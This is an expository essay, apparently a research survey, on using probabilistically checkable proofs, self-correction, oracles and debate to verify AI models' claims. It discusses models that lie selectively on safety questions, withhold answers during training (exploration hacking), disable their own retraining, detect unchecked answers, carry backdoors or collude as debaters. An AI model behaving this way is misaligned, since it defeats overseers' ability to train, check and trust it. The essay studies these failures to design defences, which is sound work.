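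The honest prover must also know a complete satisfying assignment and copy it into every list, which is routine but very long work. Dinur proves the walk theorem for each set of lists separately, so an honest mistake is amplified just as a lie is. If an otherwise correct assignment has one wrong value and the prover copies it faithfully, that value appears in the list of every vertex within t steps, and the share of checks that fail may grow by a factor of about t.

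The prover must fill in all the lists from one fixed assignment. *Gap Amplification for Reconfiguration Problems* (2023) studies problems in which one satisfying assignment is changed into another, one vertex at a time. While the copies in a cloud are changing from a to b, some have the old value and others the new one, so equality constraints fail even though both assignments are valid. The paper avoids these failures by enlarging the alphabet so that a vertex can have the value ab, which stands for both a and b.

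The prover must also fix the lists before the verifier chooses a walk. On the ring of 1,001 vertices, every ten-step walk can be coloured perfectly on its own. A prover who saw the walk first could therefore write two matching lists for it and never fail a check.

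## What spread-out errors would change in training

Training lowers the share of checks that a model fails, but rarely to zero. The average error rate η is the share it still fails after training, averaged over the training distribution (the mix of tasks it trains on). UK AISI expects that guarantees from learning theory, the mathematical study of what training can achieve, will usually be for a success rate of 1 − ε, for some small ε. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the same mix. A capable model could instead fail selectively, for example by answering 999 routine questions honestly and lying on the one that matters most.

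Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider how useful such a guarantee would be. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent is trained through debates in which a judge rewards the winner. They assume that training keeps its error rate below ε and that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. The arrangement is still safe if sabotage takes Z bad actions and the agent can't take that many in one run.

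Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.001, which allows ten bad actions on average. That average is safe if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but it gives no protection if one is enough. Even a threshold of 50 may be too low, because the average allows 1,000 bad actions over 100 runs, and an agent that could choose when to misbehave might take them all in a single run. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining and on resetting the data centre between runs to keep errors from adding up in this way.

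UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that retraining during use limits only the average loss, so individual errors can still occur. It asks whether anything could restrict what a system can do in the fraction ε of cases where it may still fail. An encoding that spreads errors might do this if it made every lie cause errors in more than ε of cases.

### How many lies an average can hide

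The following bound is an original derivation, not a published result, but it needs only simple averaging. Suppose a model makes many claims and supplies separately encoded evidence for each. A false claim fails at least a share γ of its own checks, whatever the model writes. The trainer picks a random claim from the training mix, then a random check of that claim. If a fraction f of the claims are lies, the check fails with probability at least fγ. That probability can't exceed the average error rate, so

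f ≤ η/γ.

With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, at most 1% of the claims can be lies, which still allows 10,000 lies in a million claims.

This is a large improvement when the evidence is long. If each claim comes with a 1,000-line proof and a lie needs only one false line, γ is 0.001 and the bound is 100%, so every claim could be false. Raising γ to 0.1 lowers the bound to 1%. Reading each proof in full would lower it to 0.1%, but would take much more work.

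But the 1% bound doesn't limit which claims are false. If questions about the model's own safety make up 0.5% of the training mix, the model could lie in answer to all of them and stay within the bound.

### Putting every claim into one encoding

These lies survive because separately encoded claims do not affect one another's checks. Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, describes a similar weakness in CDs and DVDs. The format splits the data into small blocks, encodes each block separately and scatters the encoding across the disc. This works well against scratches, but someone who wants to destroy a particular block only has to damage its encoding, a very small part of the disc.

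A joint encoding treats "all of these claims are true" as a single statement. One false claim makes the whole statement false, which causes at least a fraction γ of all the checks to fail. If the average error rate η is below γ, no false claim can remain. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the error rate is a hundredth of the minimum that one false claim would cause.

The trainer could also divide a million claims into M equal groups and encode the claims in each group together. Each group that contains a lie adds at least γ/M to the average error rate, so an error rate below γ/M rules out every lie. The table applies this calculation, which is also original, with γ = 0.1.

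| Groups | Claims in each | Groups that could contain lies if η = 0.1% | Error rate below which no lie can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, any number of groups below 100 is enough. There could be as many lies in the second row as in the first, since every claim in those ten groups could be false.

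Joint encoding would also make rare lies easy to measure. UK AISI lists as an open problem how to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to find by random sampling. One lie in a million claims is that rare, but if joint encoding made the lie cause a tenth of the checks to fail, a small random sample of checks would be likely to catch it.

The biggest problem is that honest mistakes fail the checks just as lies do. A model that gets one claim in 10,000 wrong makes about 100 mistakes in a million claims. The joint statement is then false, and at least 10% of its checks fail whatever evidence the model supplies. Correcting 99 of the mistakes still leaves at least 10% failing, and a failed check may not show which claim is wrong. The checks would therefore give little guidance in training until the model stopped making mistakes. UK AISI's list includes research on letting models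 decline to answer, which would help, but a dishonest model could then leave out anything incriminating.

Length is another drawback. If each of the million claims has a proof of 1,000 symbols, the proofs total a billion symbols. A quasi-linear PCP that multiplied this length by the square of its logarithm would be about 900 billion symbols long. The model would also have to rewrite a large share of the codeword for every new answer, even one that added only a single claim.

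Users would want to look up one claim without decoding all the others. Locally decodable codes allow this even when the codeword is damaged. Trevisan reports that binary codes with two readings per lookup must be exponentially long, like the Hadamard code. The length can be polynomial if the number of readings may grow with the message length.

### When lying stops paying

The bounds so far start from a known error rate. A trainer might also ask whether training would push a model towards honesty in the first place. Suppose a lie earns the model a gain G in reward, and the trainer makes k independent checks and subtracts a penalty P if any of them fails. By the sampling formula, lying doesn't pay if

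P × (1 − (1 − γ)^k) > G.

This inequality is also an original derivation, and it assumes that the model keeps the gain even when caught. With γ = 0.1 and ten checks, the penalty must exceed 1.54 times the gain. For a lie that fails only one check in a million, it must be about 100,000 times the gain.

Adding checks can weaken the incentive to be honest if an honest model sometimes fails them too, because only the difference between its chance of a penalty and the liar's deters lying. Suppose honest evidence fails 0.1% of checks, a lie fails 10%, and any failure triggers the penalty. With 45 checks, the liar is penalized 99% of the time and the honest model 4% of the time. With 1,000 checks, the liar is almost always penalized, but so is the honest model 63% of the time, and the penalty has to rise to 2.7 times the gain from lying.

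A penalty deters a model only if the trainer can apply it. Buhl and colleagues mention that an agent might disable its own retraining. If a lie let it do this, the trainer couldn't offset the gain from the lie with a later penalty.

The checks must also continue as they did in training. If the trainer checks only one in 100 answers at random once the model is in use, the penalty has to be 100 times as large. If the model can tell which answers nobody will check, no penalty is large enough.

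Finally, the model must sometimes answer honestly during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen high-reward behaviour that the model actually produces. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answer so that training can't reinforce it. A model that withheld honest answers in this way could be penalised for every lie and learn only which lies are penalised least.

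Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their argument. One test they suggest is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it hadn't been holding back.

### Making a mostly correct program correct everywhere

Another approach is to remove the effect of badly placed errors without finding them. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response determines the result. Buhl and colleagues would accept a research paper only if it passed several debates. Repetition helps against random errors, but a model can lie about the same question every time.

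For some problems, the user can work out the answer to one question from the replies to others. Computer scientists call this a worst-case to average-case reduction, because it turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very probably right on any given input. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, trace the method to Beaver and Feigenbaum and credit Richard Lipton with first stating it for polynomials. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used the same idea to correct linear functions.

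For a polynomial of degree d, the method is the random-line self-correction described earlier, but it uses a program's answers at d + 1 points instead of a table's entries. If the program is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, the method fails with probability at most (d + 1)δ, as Sudan, Redlich and Saraf show in *Advanced Complexity Theory* (2007).

Take f(u, v) = u + v − 2uv, with numbers that wrap around at 101, and suppose the program always gives a false answer at the point (3, 4). The user instead takes three steps from that point in the direction (10, 20) and asks about (13, 24), (23, 44) and (33, 64). The correct replies are 19, 63 and 14. Because f has degree 2, its value at the starting point is three times the first reply, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 57 − 189 + 14 = −118, which wraps around to 84, the correct value of f(3, 4).

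A liar who picks the worst 1% of inputs to corrupt does no better than one who corrupts 1% at random. For degree 2, the method then fails at most 3% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 random lines fails less than once in a million.

A harder example is the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row and each column. A 10-by-10 matrix has 3,628,800 such products, and nobody knows a fast method for large matrices. But the permanent is a polynomial of degree 10 in the 100 entries, so 11 runs of a program that is right on 99% of matrices give the right answer for any matrix at least 89% of the time. With better decoding, a program that is right on more than two thirds of inputs is enough if the degree is above 9 and the field has more than 12 times as many elements as the degree, according to *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques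 in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019).

### Which problems allow random questions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to machine learning in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector is 90% accurate, but the company has given it a backdoor, a hidden rule that clears certain people's returns. Earlier work had shown that a backdoor can be impossible to detect without breaking standard cryptography. Their approach aims to remove the backdoor without detecting it, which they compare to washing hands to remove germs that nobody can see.

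They give the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around at a limit n, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the majority answer over 101 rounds is wrong about 1% of the time.

This depends on the errors being random. If n is a million, a liar could treat 7 as 8 whenever it is the first number in an addition, which affects only one addition in a million. The corrected program would still compute 7 + u first, so it would nearly always give 8 + y. The methods Goldwasser and colleagues propose for models avoid this problem by making each query look like a random draw from the whole population.

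A similar weakness affects a common defence called randomized smoothing, which queries a model at several points close to the input. An attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood while barely affecting overall accuracy. Asking a chatbot the same question in ten wordings probably has this weakness too, since a model that understands the question will recognise it in every version.

The defence by Goldwasser and colleagues works only if the true labels are close to a function with suitable structure, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. It guarantees answers that are accurate on average, though not in every case, and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. A tax authority would have to know that fraud follows such a pattern before relying on the defence.

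Feigenbaum and Fortnow call the general requirement random self-reducibility. The user must be able to compute the answer quickly from the answers to random questions, and the distribution of each question may depend only on the length of the original question. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that the hardest problems in NP have no such method that chooses all its questions before receiving any answers, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most researchers believe that this hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, never ends. According to *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013), Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to methods whose random questions concern a different problem in NP. These results don't rule out methods whose later questions depend on earlier answers.

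A low-degree extension gives any table of yes-or-no answers the necessary structure. Twenty bits are enough to number 1,048,576 questions, and the extension of their answers is a polynomial of degree 20 in 20 variables. Over the field of 101 elements, a user can recover any answer from 21 random points. If the model is wrong at 1% of all points, each attempt succeeds at least 79% of the time, and the user can make errors as rare as they like by repeating the attempt and taking the majority answer.

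The extension is also a joint encoding of the model's answers. If the model lied in one of its 1,048,576 answers and kept every other point consistent with that lie, it would be wrong at 82% of the points. To measure that error rate, however, a trainer needs the correct values at random points. Most of these points do not correspond to any question that anyone would ask, and at two thirds of them the correct value depends on all the answers.

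## Why the standard encodings fail when a person is the judge

When the correct answers are a person's judgements, a trainer can't simply ask for the values of their low-degree extension at random points. Suppose the contract-drafting model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe writes a contract of 1,024 passages and claims that all of them are sound, meaning that a particular legal expert would approve each one. The procedure for checking this claim is easy to state: show the expert every passage, and accept if he approves them all. But nobody can write down the rule by which he decides.

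Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an oracle. Anyone can ask an oracle questions, but nobody can inspect how it works. An oracle can also stand for a laboratory experiment or a large database. In the usual model, the prover and the verifier can both consult the oracle. For the contract, this means assuming that the AI model can predict the expert's verdicts, so only the verifier's questions take up his time. The aim is to check the claim with far fewer than 1,024 of those questions.

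### Points with no verdict

After arithmetisation, the verifier needs the values of polynomials at random field elements. Take a contract with only four passages, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let O be 1 for a passage that the expert approves and 0 for one that he rejects. The low-degree extension of his verdicts is

(1 − u)(1 − v)O(00) + (1 − u)vO(01) + u(1 − v)O(10) + uvO(11).

At the point u = 3, v = 5, this comes to 8O(00) − 10O(01) − 12O(10) + 15O(11). It equals 1 if he approves all four passages and 11 if he rejects only passage 01.

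The verifier can't ask the expert about passage (3, 5), because there is no such passage. She can calculate the value from his real verdicts, but she needs all four. With 1,024 passages, the extension has ten variables, and its value depends on all 1,024 verdicts unless one of the coordinates is 0 or 1. The sum-check protocol ends with this kind of calculation, so it saves the expert no work.

A neural network trained to imitate the expert would remove the obstacle, because a network is an explicit circuit that can be arithmetised. But the proof would then be about the network's verdicts, including those the expert would disagree with.

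### One changed verdict

An encoding that avoided field elements would still fail for this contract. Suppose a protocol always accepts an honest prover, and the verifier asks the expert about at most q of the contract's 1,024 passages. When the expert fully approves the contract, there is at least one passage that the verifier asks about with probability q/1,024 or less.

Now suppose the expert rejects that passage. A dishonest prover can send the messages it would have sent if he had approved it. The verifier sees no difference unless she asks about that passage, so she accepts the bad contract with probability at least 1 − q/1,024. To reject it half of the time, she has to ask about at least 512 passages. The argument holds whatever the format of the messages, so it applies to PCPs, codes and long conversations between the prover and the verifier.

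The dishonest prover doesn't need unusual computing power either, since it only follows the honest procedure with one verdict changed. This matters because cryptographers often settle for arguments, which are proofs that have to be sound only against provers with limited computing time and in exchange can be extremely short. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that even with this concession, no succinct argument can handle every computation that queries a random oracle, whose answers come from coin tosses. According to Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, this result covers any argument in which the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle grows more slowly than the number the computation asks, even if she can talk with the prover at length. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On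 the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, had already proved several impossibility results for probabilistic proofs with natural oracles.

The theorem is about methods that have to work for every computation, so it doesn't rule out methods that work only for some, such as computations whose result stays correct despite a few wrong answers.

### What an oracle does to the known theorems

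A theorem relativises if it remains true whenever all parties are given the same oracle. Most theorems of complexity theory relativise, but the main results on interactive proofs and PCPs don't, which surprised the people who found them. In the 1980s, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which some claims of the form "there is no solution" have no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. In 1989, Fortnow and three colleagues found interactive proofs for all such claims. Adi Shamir then extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

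In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow constructed an oracle with which the PCP theorem fails. With this oracle, for every fixed k, some claims in NP have no PCP whose verifier reads only n^k bits of the proof, even if the verifier can use any polynomial number of random bits.

Each of his claims is that the oracle approves at least one string of length n^(2k). For contracts, this means that the expert would approve some clause of a given length, and an honest prover could write that clause down. If k = 1 and n = 10, the clause has 100 bits and the verifier reads ten bits of the proof. For any one set of coin tosses, those ten bits have only 1,024 possible values. Even if she asks the expert 1,000 questions for each value, she can reach only about a million clauses out of more than 10^30, so there must be clauses that she almost never asks about. If the expert approves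 one of those and nothing else, the claim is true, but to her it looks almost the same as when he approves nothing. She therefore can't always accept the true claim and usually reject the false one.

The trouble is partly that the verifier has to read a whole clause before she can ask the oracle about it. Fortnow also considered a verifier who marks a stretch of the proof and lets the oracle read it there. Every claim in NP then has a proof that very small checks can verify, whatever the oracle, but a false claim may fail only one of these checks. Jutla, Patthak and Rudra, in *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, found that the gap amplification step of the PCP theorem does relativise, and they traced this to how the verifier accesses the oracle.

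Fortnow's oracle is a special construction, but for interactive proofs such oracles are not rare. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that, relative to a random oracle, interactive proofs fall short of PSPACE with probability 1. They also proved a similar result for proofs with several provers whom the verifier keeps apart.

One example is the claim that the oracle approves an odd number of strings of length n. For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and a computer with little memory could count the approved ones. A verifier who asks 1,000 questions has, on average, about a 0.1% chance of asking about any given string. Changing the oracle's verdict on one string makes a true claim false, but changes her probability of accepting by at most her chance of asking about that string. To be sound, she would have to go from accepting more than two thirds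 of the time to accepting less than one third of the time.

Chang and colleagues then dropped the gap requirement. If the verifier only has to accept true claims more than half of the time and false ones less than half, interactive proofs again cover exactly PSPACE, relative to every oracle. The main part of the method works as follows when a prover claims that a computation of 2^20 steps accepts.

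1. The verifier asks for the state of the computation at the halfway point.
2. She tosses a coin to choose the first or the second half, and asks for the halfway point of that.
3. After 20 rounds a single step is left. She checks it herself, with one question to the oracle if the step needs it.

If the claim is false, at least one of the two halves must be wrong at every stage, so she finds an error with probability at least 1 in 1,048,576, about the same as finding one lie among a million claims with a single random check. Local checks still work with an oracle, but there is no longer a general way to make a false claim fail a large share of them.

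### Does a safety result have to relativise?

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes a conclusion from UK AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that the verifiers are people. We can ask people questions, but we can't write them out as circuits or extend their opinions to field elements.

The team offers this rule as a heuristic. They have no exact definition of a result that doesn't relativise, and they would welcome a counterexample, since methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule doesn't apply where a stronger verifier than a person is available. A result that relativises may still be useless, because an oracle represents what people can't explain about their own judgement but not what AI models can't work out.

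The history of interactive proofs is another reason to treat the rule as a default. Shamir's theorem is true, yet it fails with almost every oracle, and Chang and colleagues concluded that results about random oracles aren't a reliable guide to what is true without an oracle. A human expert falls between these two cases. We can't write down how he judges, but his verdicts aren't random, and he will probably treat two nearly identical passages alike. A method that relied on such regularities might work with him even if it failed with a random oracle.

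Formal checking works well when the task has a precise definition. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. Chen and colleagues explain that soundness is standard and covers every question, while completeness holds only on average over the questions the model is likely to receive. Such a model may fail to prove some correct answers, but it will very rarely get a false one accepted. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can prove this by showing that 21 divides both numbers and that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. Anything that divides both numbers must also divide the right-hand side, so no common divisor is larger than 21. The verifier can check this proof without knowing how often the model is wrong.

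OpenAI's alignment team recruited the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in 2022, hoping that results such as the PCP theorem might show how a weak verifier could force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, objects in *Theory and AI Alignment* that these theorems require a mathematical statement to verify, and he doubts that the most important questions take that form. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as mathematics, and he suspects that doing so is most of the problem.

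Oracles partly answer this objection, because the contract claim needs only a formal rule for combining the expert's verdicts, not a definition of a sound passage. But the expert must be able to give those verdicts. A lawyer can judge a passage by reading it, but there may be nothing anyone could read that would let them judge whether an AI will behave well in a situation it has never faced.

### If the judge were a polynomial

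The contract would be much easier to check if the expert could answer at field elements. Suppose he approves passages 01 and 10 and rejects 00 and 11. The extension of his verdicts is then u + v − 2uv. If a dishonest prover claims that the expert approves both 01 and 11, the verifier can test both claims with a single question, working modulo 101.

1. She draws the line through the two points, which consists of the points (t, 1). At t = 0 it passes through 01, and at t = 1 through 11.
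2. The prover states a polynomial in t, of degree at most 2, for the values along that line. The correct one is 1 − t. To match the claims, the dishonest prover has to state one that equals 1 at both t = 0 and t = 1, such as the constant 1.
3. She picks a random t and asks the oracle for the value at (t, 1). If t = 10, the oracle answers −9, which wraps around to 92, and the prover's polynomial gives 1.

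The two polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/101. The same method handles all 1,024 passages at once if she replaces the line with a curve through all their points. Along that curve, the extension is a polynomial of degree at most 10,230. Over a field of about ten million elements, one question exposes any false verdict on the list with a probability of about 99.9%. The verifier still has to read about 10,000 coefficients, but she queries the oracle only once.

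Chen and colleagues have a protocol that also needs just one oracle query and requires less work from the verifier, whose running time is roughly proportional to the length of the input. It covers general computations with a low-degree oracle, including those in which later questions depend on earlier answers, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing time.

Fortnow had found an early form of this workaround. For any set of yes-or-no answers, however hard to compute, he described an oracle containing them along with the values of low-degree extensions. With that oracle, interactive proofs again reach all of PSPACE. The standard proofs therefore fail because an ordinary oracle lacks algebraic structure, not because its questions are hard. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson later used the name algebrisation for the weaker requirement that a result hold when the verifier may query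 a low-degree extension of the oracle.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the owner of a database could meet the requirement by computing the extension and answering queries about it. The verifier would have to trust the owner to do this correctly. A legal expert can't do the same without judging every passage. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If an expert's judgement followed such a simple pattern, it might be possible to fill in the missing values, but they don't show that any human judgement follows one.

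### Signed verdicts

The expert could also sign his verdicts with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The lower bounds depend on the prover being free to replace a real verdict with a false one. If the expert signs each passage together with his answer, the prover would have to forge a signature to do that.

Checking a signature is a formal computation, so the standard methods can encode it. Goldwasser and Kalai show that the prover can give a short proof that it followed the procedure using properly signed answers, even when a single wrong answer would change the result. The verifier doesn't query the oracle and doesn't have to read each signature. Soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the signer keeping the key secret and signing only genuine answers.

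Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, arrived at signed oracles independently while studying how to keep data confidential. For example, an employer may want proof that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records behind a physician's judgement. They proved that no method can offer such privacy for every computation with a random oracle, even if the verifier may work for as long as the computation itself. Such privacy becomes possible when the oracle signs its answers.

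The owner of a database can automate signing, so it takes little effort. With the contract, signing saves the verifier's time but not the expert's, because a model that predicts his verdicts can't produce his signature. He has to judge all 1,024 passages himself. This is worth the effort if many people later rely on the same contract, because each of them can check the proof without consulting him again.

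### An opponent who points to the mistake

Debate keeps the same expert and adds a second prover who argues the opposite side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Suppose one model, Alice, claims that the whole contract is sound, and another, Bob, disputes it. Bob names a passage, and the verifier shows it to the expert. If the contract has a bad passage, an honest Bob can name it. If it has none, Alice wins whichever passage he picks. The verifier needs only one verdict from the expert, whereas with a single prover it would need at least 512 for an even chance of exposing a lie.

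Adding an opponent also fixes the method that repeatedly halves a long computation. Bob knows which half contains the error, so he chooses the half to check instead of leaving it to a coin flip. After 20 rounds the verifier is certain to reach a wrong step, whereas with coin flips her chance is about one in a million. She asks only about real passages or real steps, so debate works with any oracle.

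The power of debate grows with the number of turns. A judge who decides alone can settle problems that can be solved quickly, and a judge who hears one statement from one side can settle problems in NP. Each further turn adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the claim's length, debate reaches all of PSPACE, and this result relativises. The full reason for a verdict is a tree of every argument and possible reply, which is far too large to show anyone, but a debate follows only one path through it.

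*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that the verifier must look up in the input and the transcript to decide correctly. It bounds this number in terms of a circuit that computes the answer.

- If the circuit has depth D, at most D + 1 bits are enough. The debaters descend through it together, each pointing to the input that supports their side, until they reach one bit that the verifier can look up.
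- If the circuit has s gates, at most log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The verifier reads his pointer, the output of that gate and its two inputs.

A tree of "and" gates that combines 1,024 verdicts has a depth of ten, so the contract needs at most 11 bits, ten to name a passage and one for the expert's verdict. This is close to the minimum, because a verifier who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on all n input bits, she must read at least log₂ n bits, which is ten here. Letting her choose positions at random saves at most about three bits.

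The paper's main theorem is that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Its conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, whatever the complexity of the problem. That is actually the minimum when the answer depends on every bit. The guaranteed maximum also depends on the size of the circuit that judges the debate, but it is only 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

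These are bits, not human judgements, and a person may have to read a passage for an hour before giving a one-bit verdict on it. The paper leaves open how many human judgements a debate needs in general. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The earlier work on doubly-efficient debate is stricter, since it requires the honest debater to win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier may ask the oracle only a few questions, ideally a constant number.

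Every version relies on one debater being honest. If Bob colludes with Alice, he can name a sound passage, and the verifier will accept a bad contract every time, whereas eleven random checks would have had a 1% chance of finding the fault. Chen and colleagues also question whether the two models would have equal abilities and the right incentives to oppose each other. They point out that Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. That is plausible for the contract, where Bob only has to find one passage that the expert would reject, but less so for a long chain of reasoning, because a dishonest debater can construct an argument whose flaw is very hard for anyone to find.

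## Answers that survive a few wrong steps

The contract was hard to check because one bad passage makes the whole claim false. Many questions don't depend on every judgement in this way. If 700 of 1,000 reviewers reject a proposal, misrecording a few votes doesn't change the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers are wrong, whichever answers those are. The contract check has no useful robustness by this definition.

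Robustness supplies the gap that the standard encodings couldn't create for human judgements. Suppose the true output is "no" and a prover claims "yes". More than a fraction ε of the answers it offers in support must be false, because with fewer false answers the output would still be "no". If the verifier puts 2/ε randomly chosen questions to the oracle herself, the chance that she misses every false answer is at most

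(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e²,

or about 13.5%, however many judgements there are in total.

A prover has to change at least 200 of the 1,000 answers to tie the vote and 201 to reverse it. If a fifth of the answers are false, ten checks will all pass about 11% of the time, and 21 checks give a 99% chance of finding a false answer.

| Split of 1,000 votes | Votes that must change | Checks (2 divided by that share) | Chance that they all pass | Checks for a 99% chance of detection |
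|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 100 | 400 | 5 | 7.8% | 10 |
| 700 to 300 | 200 | 10 | 10.7% | 21 |
| 600 to 400 | 100 | 20 | 12.2% | 44 |
| 510 to 490 | 10 | 200 | 13.4% | 459 |
| 501 to 499 | 1 | 2,000 | 13.5% | 4,603 |

In the bottom row, reading every vote would take less work. The definition requires the same ε for every possible input, so a plain majority vote doesn't qualify, because the votes might split 501 to 499. The verifier can avoid this problem by requiring a margin. Suppose the prover must list at least 700 approvals to convince her that a majority approves. If the true number is 500 or fewer, at least 200 of the listed approvals must be false. But an honest prover with only 600 approvals can't convince her.

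Robustness also lets a verifier tolerate honest mistakes, which made joint encodings so hard to use. Suppose an honest model mispredicts 1% of the votes. The result is still right, but a verifier who makes ten checks and rejects after any failure would reject the model about 10% of the time. If she instead made 50 checks and allowed up to four failures, she would reject the honest model about once in 7,000 times, and accept a prover that had falsified a fifth of the votes less than 2% of the time.

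### Separating the judgements from the calculation

Spot checks alone don't establish that the answers lead to the claimed output. A prover could list 1,000 correct votes and announce the wrong total. But once the answers are listed, calculating the output from them no longer involves the oracle, so the standard methods for formal claims work again. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol has four steps.

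1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question with its answer. It sends the verifier a hash of the list, a short string that commits it to those entries.
2. It proves that it knows a list that matches the hash, and that running the computation with the listed answers leads to exactly the listed questions and the claimed output. For this it uses a method for very short proofs that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
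3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions. The prover reveals the entries there, with evidence that they match the hash.
4. The verifier puts each of these questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs from the prover's.

Chen and colleagues put the probability of accepting a false claim at no more than one half, allowing for the small chance that a prover breaks the cryptography. More checks quickly lower this probability. For ε = 10%, 50 checks miss every false answer about 0.5% of the time, so 50 human judgements could replace a million.

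### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Suppose the first question about a contract is which country's law applies, and the next 999 questions are about that law. A prover lies about the country and answers everything else truthfully. Nearly every entry on its list now differs from the honest list, but a check of one random answer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the lie, because the other 999 answers are correct for the questions listed. Chen and colleagues therefore count only the answers that the prover falsifies, and recompute the later questions after each change. By that measure, the computation is not robust unless the outcome for the contract is the same under either law.

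Dependent questions cause another problem in the versions of the protocol that avoid cryptography and so hold against provers with unlimited computing power. These versions use an interactive proof of proximity, which is like a PCP of proximity but replaces the written proof with a conversation. The input is the list of questions and answers, and the verifier reads a few of its entries.

Here only the prover has the list, so it could make up entries once it knows which ones she wants. She can check the answers with the oracle, but she must also check that the questions are the right ones, because otherwise the prover could truthfully answer an easier question. If all the questions depend only on the input, she can check them with an ordinary interactive proof.

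If the questions come in levels, each depending on the answers before it, the verifier works backwards. The prover shows that the questions she looked up follow from the answers one level earlier. She then looks up a few of those answers and repeats the process. But a proof of proximity establishes only that the questions follow from some list of answers close to the true one, and the prover could switch between the many such lists depending on what the verifier looks up. Robustness doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the final output, not the intermediate questions.

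Chen and colleagues close this loophole with checksums, short summaries of each level's list that the prover sends at the start. No two lists within the permitted distance of the true list have the same checksum. If the prover may change only one entry, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, these are 3 and 8. Changing the first entry gives 2 and 7, changing the third gives 2 and 5, and every other single change gives a different pair. Polynomial codes extend this to more changes, with longer checksums as more changes are allowed. In each later proof, the prover must show that its list matches the checksum, so it has to use the same list throughout.

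The table lists the resources needed for ℓ judgements in d levels, an input of length n and a circuit of depth D (the length of its longest chain of steps). It leaves out logarithmic factors and the length of each question. The versions without cryptography accept a false claim with probability at most 1/2^σ, where the verifier chooses σ.

| Version | Holds against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time | Rounds of messages |
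|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | all provers | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Questions in d levels | all provers | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| With cryptography, any questions | provers with limited computing time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | a constant number |

Without cryptography, a larger ε saves human judgements but takes more computing time. For a computation with a million judgements and ε = 10%, the product εℓ is 100,000. The verifier could treat the same computation as 0.1% robust, which would lower the product to 1,000 but require 100 times as many human judgements. She would rarely want to, since human judgements are usually the scarcer resource.

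### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate needed only one verdict on the contract because Bob could name the bad passage. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (2020), describes arguments in which a debater can't do this. They had people debate physics problems before human judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

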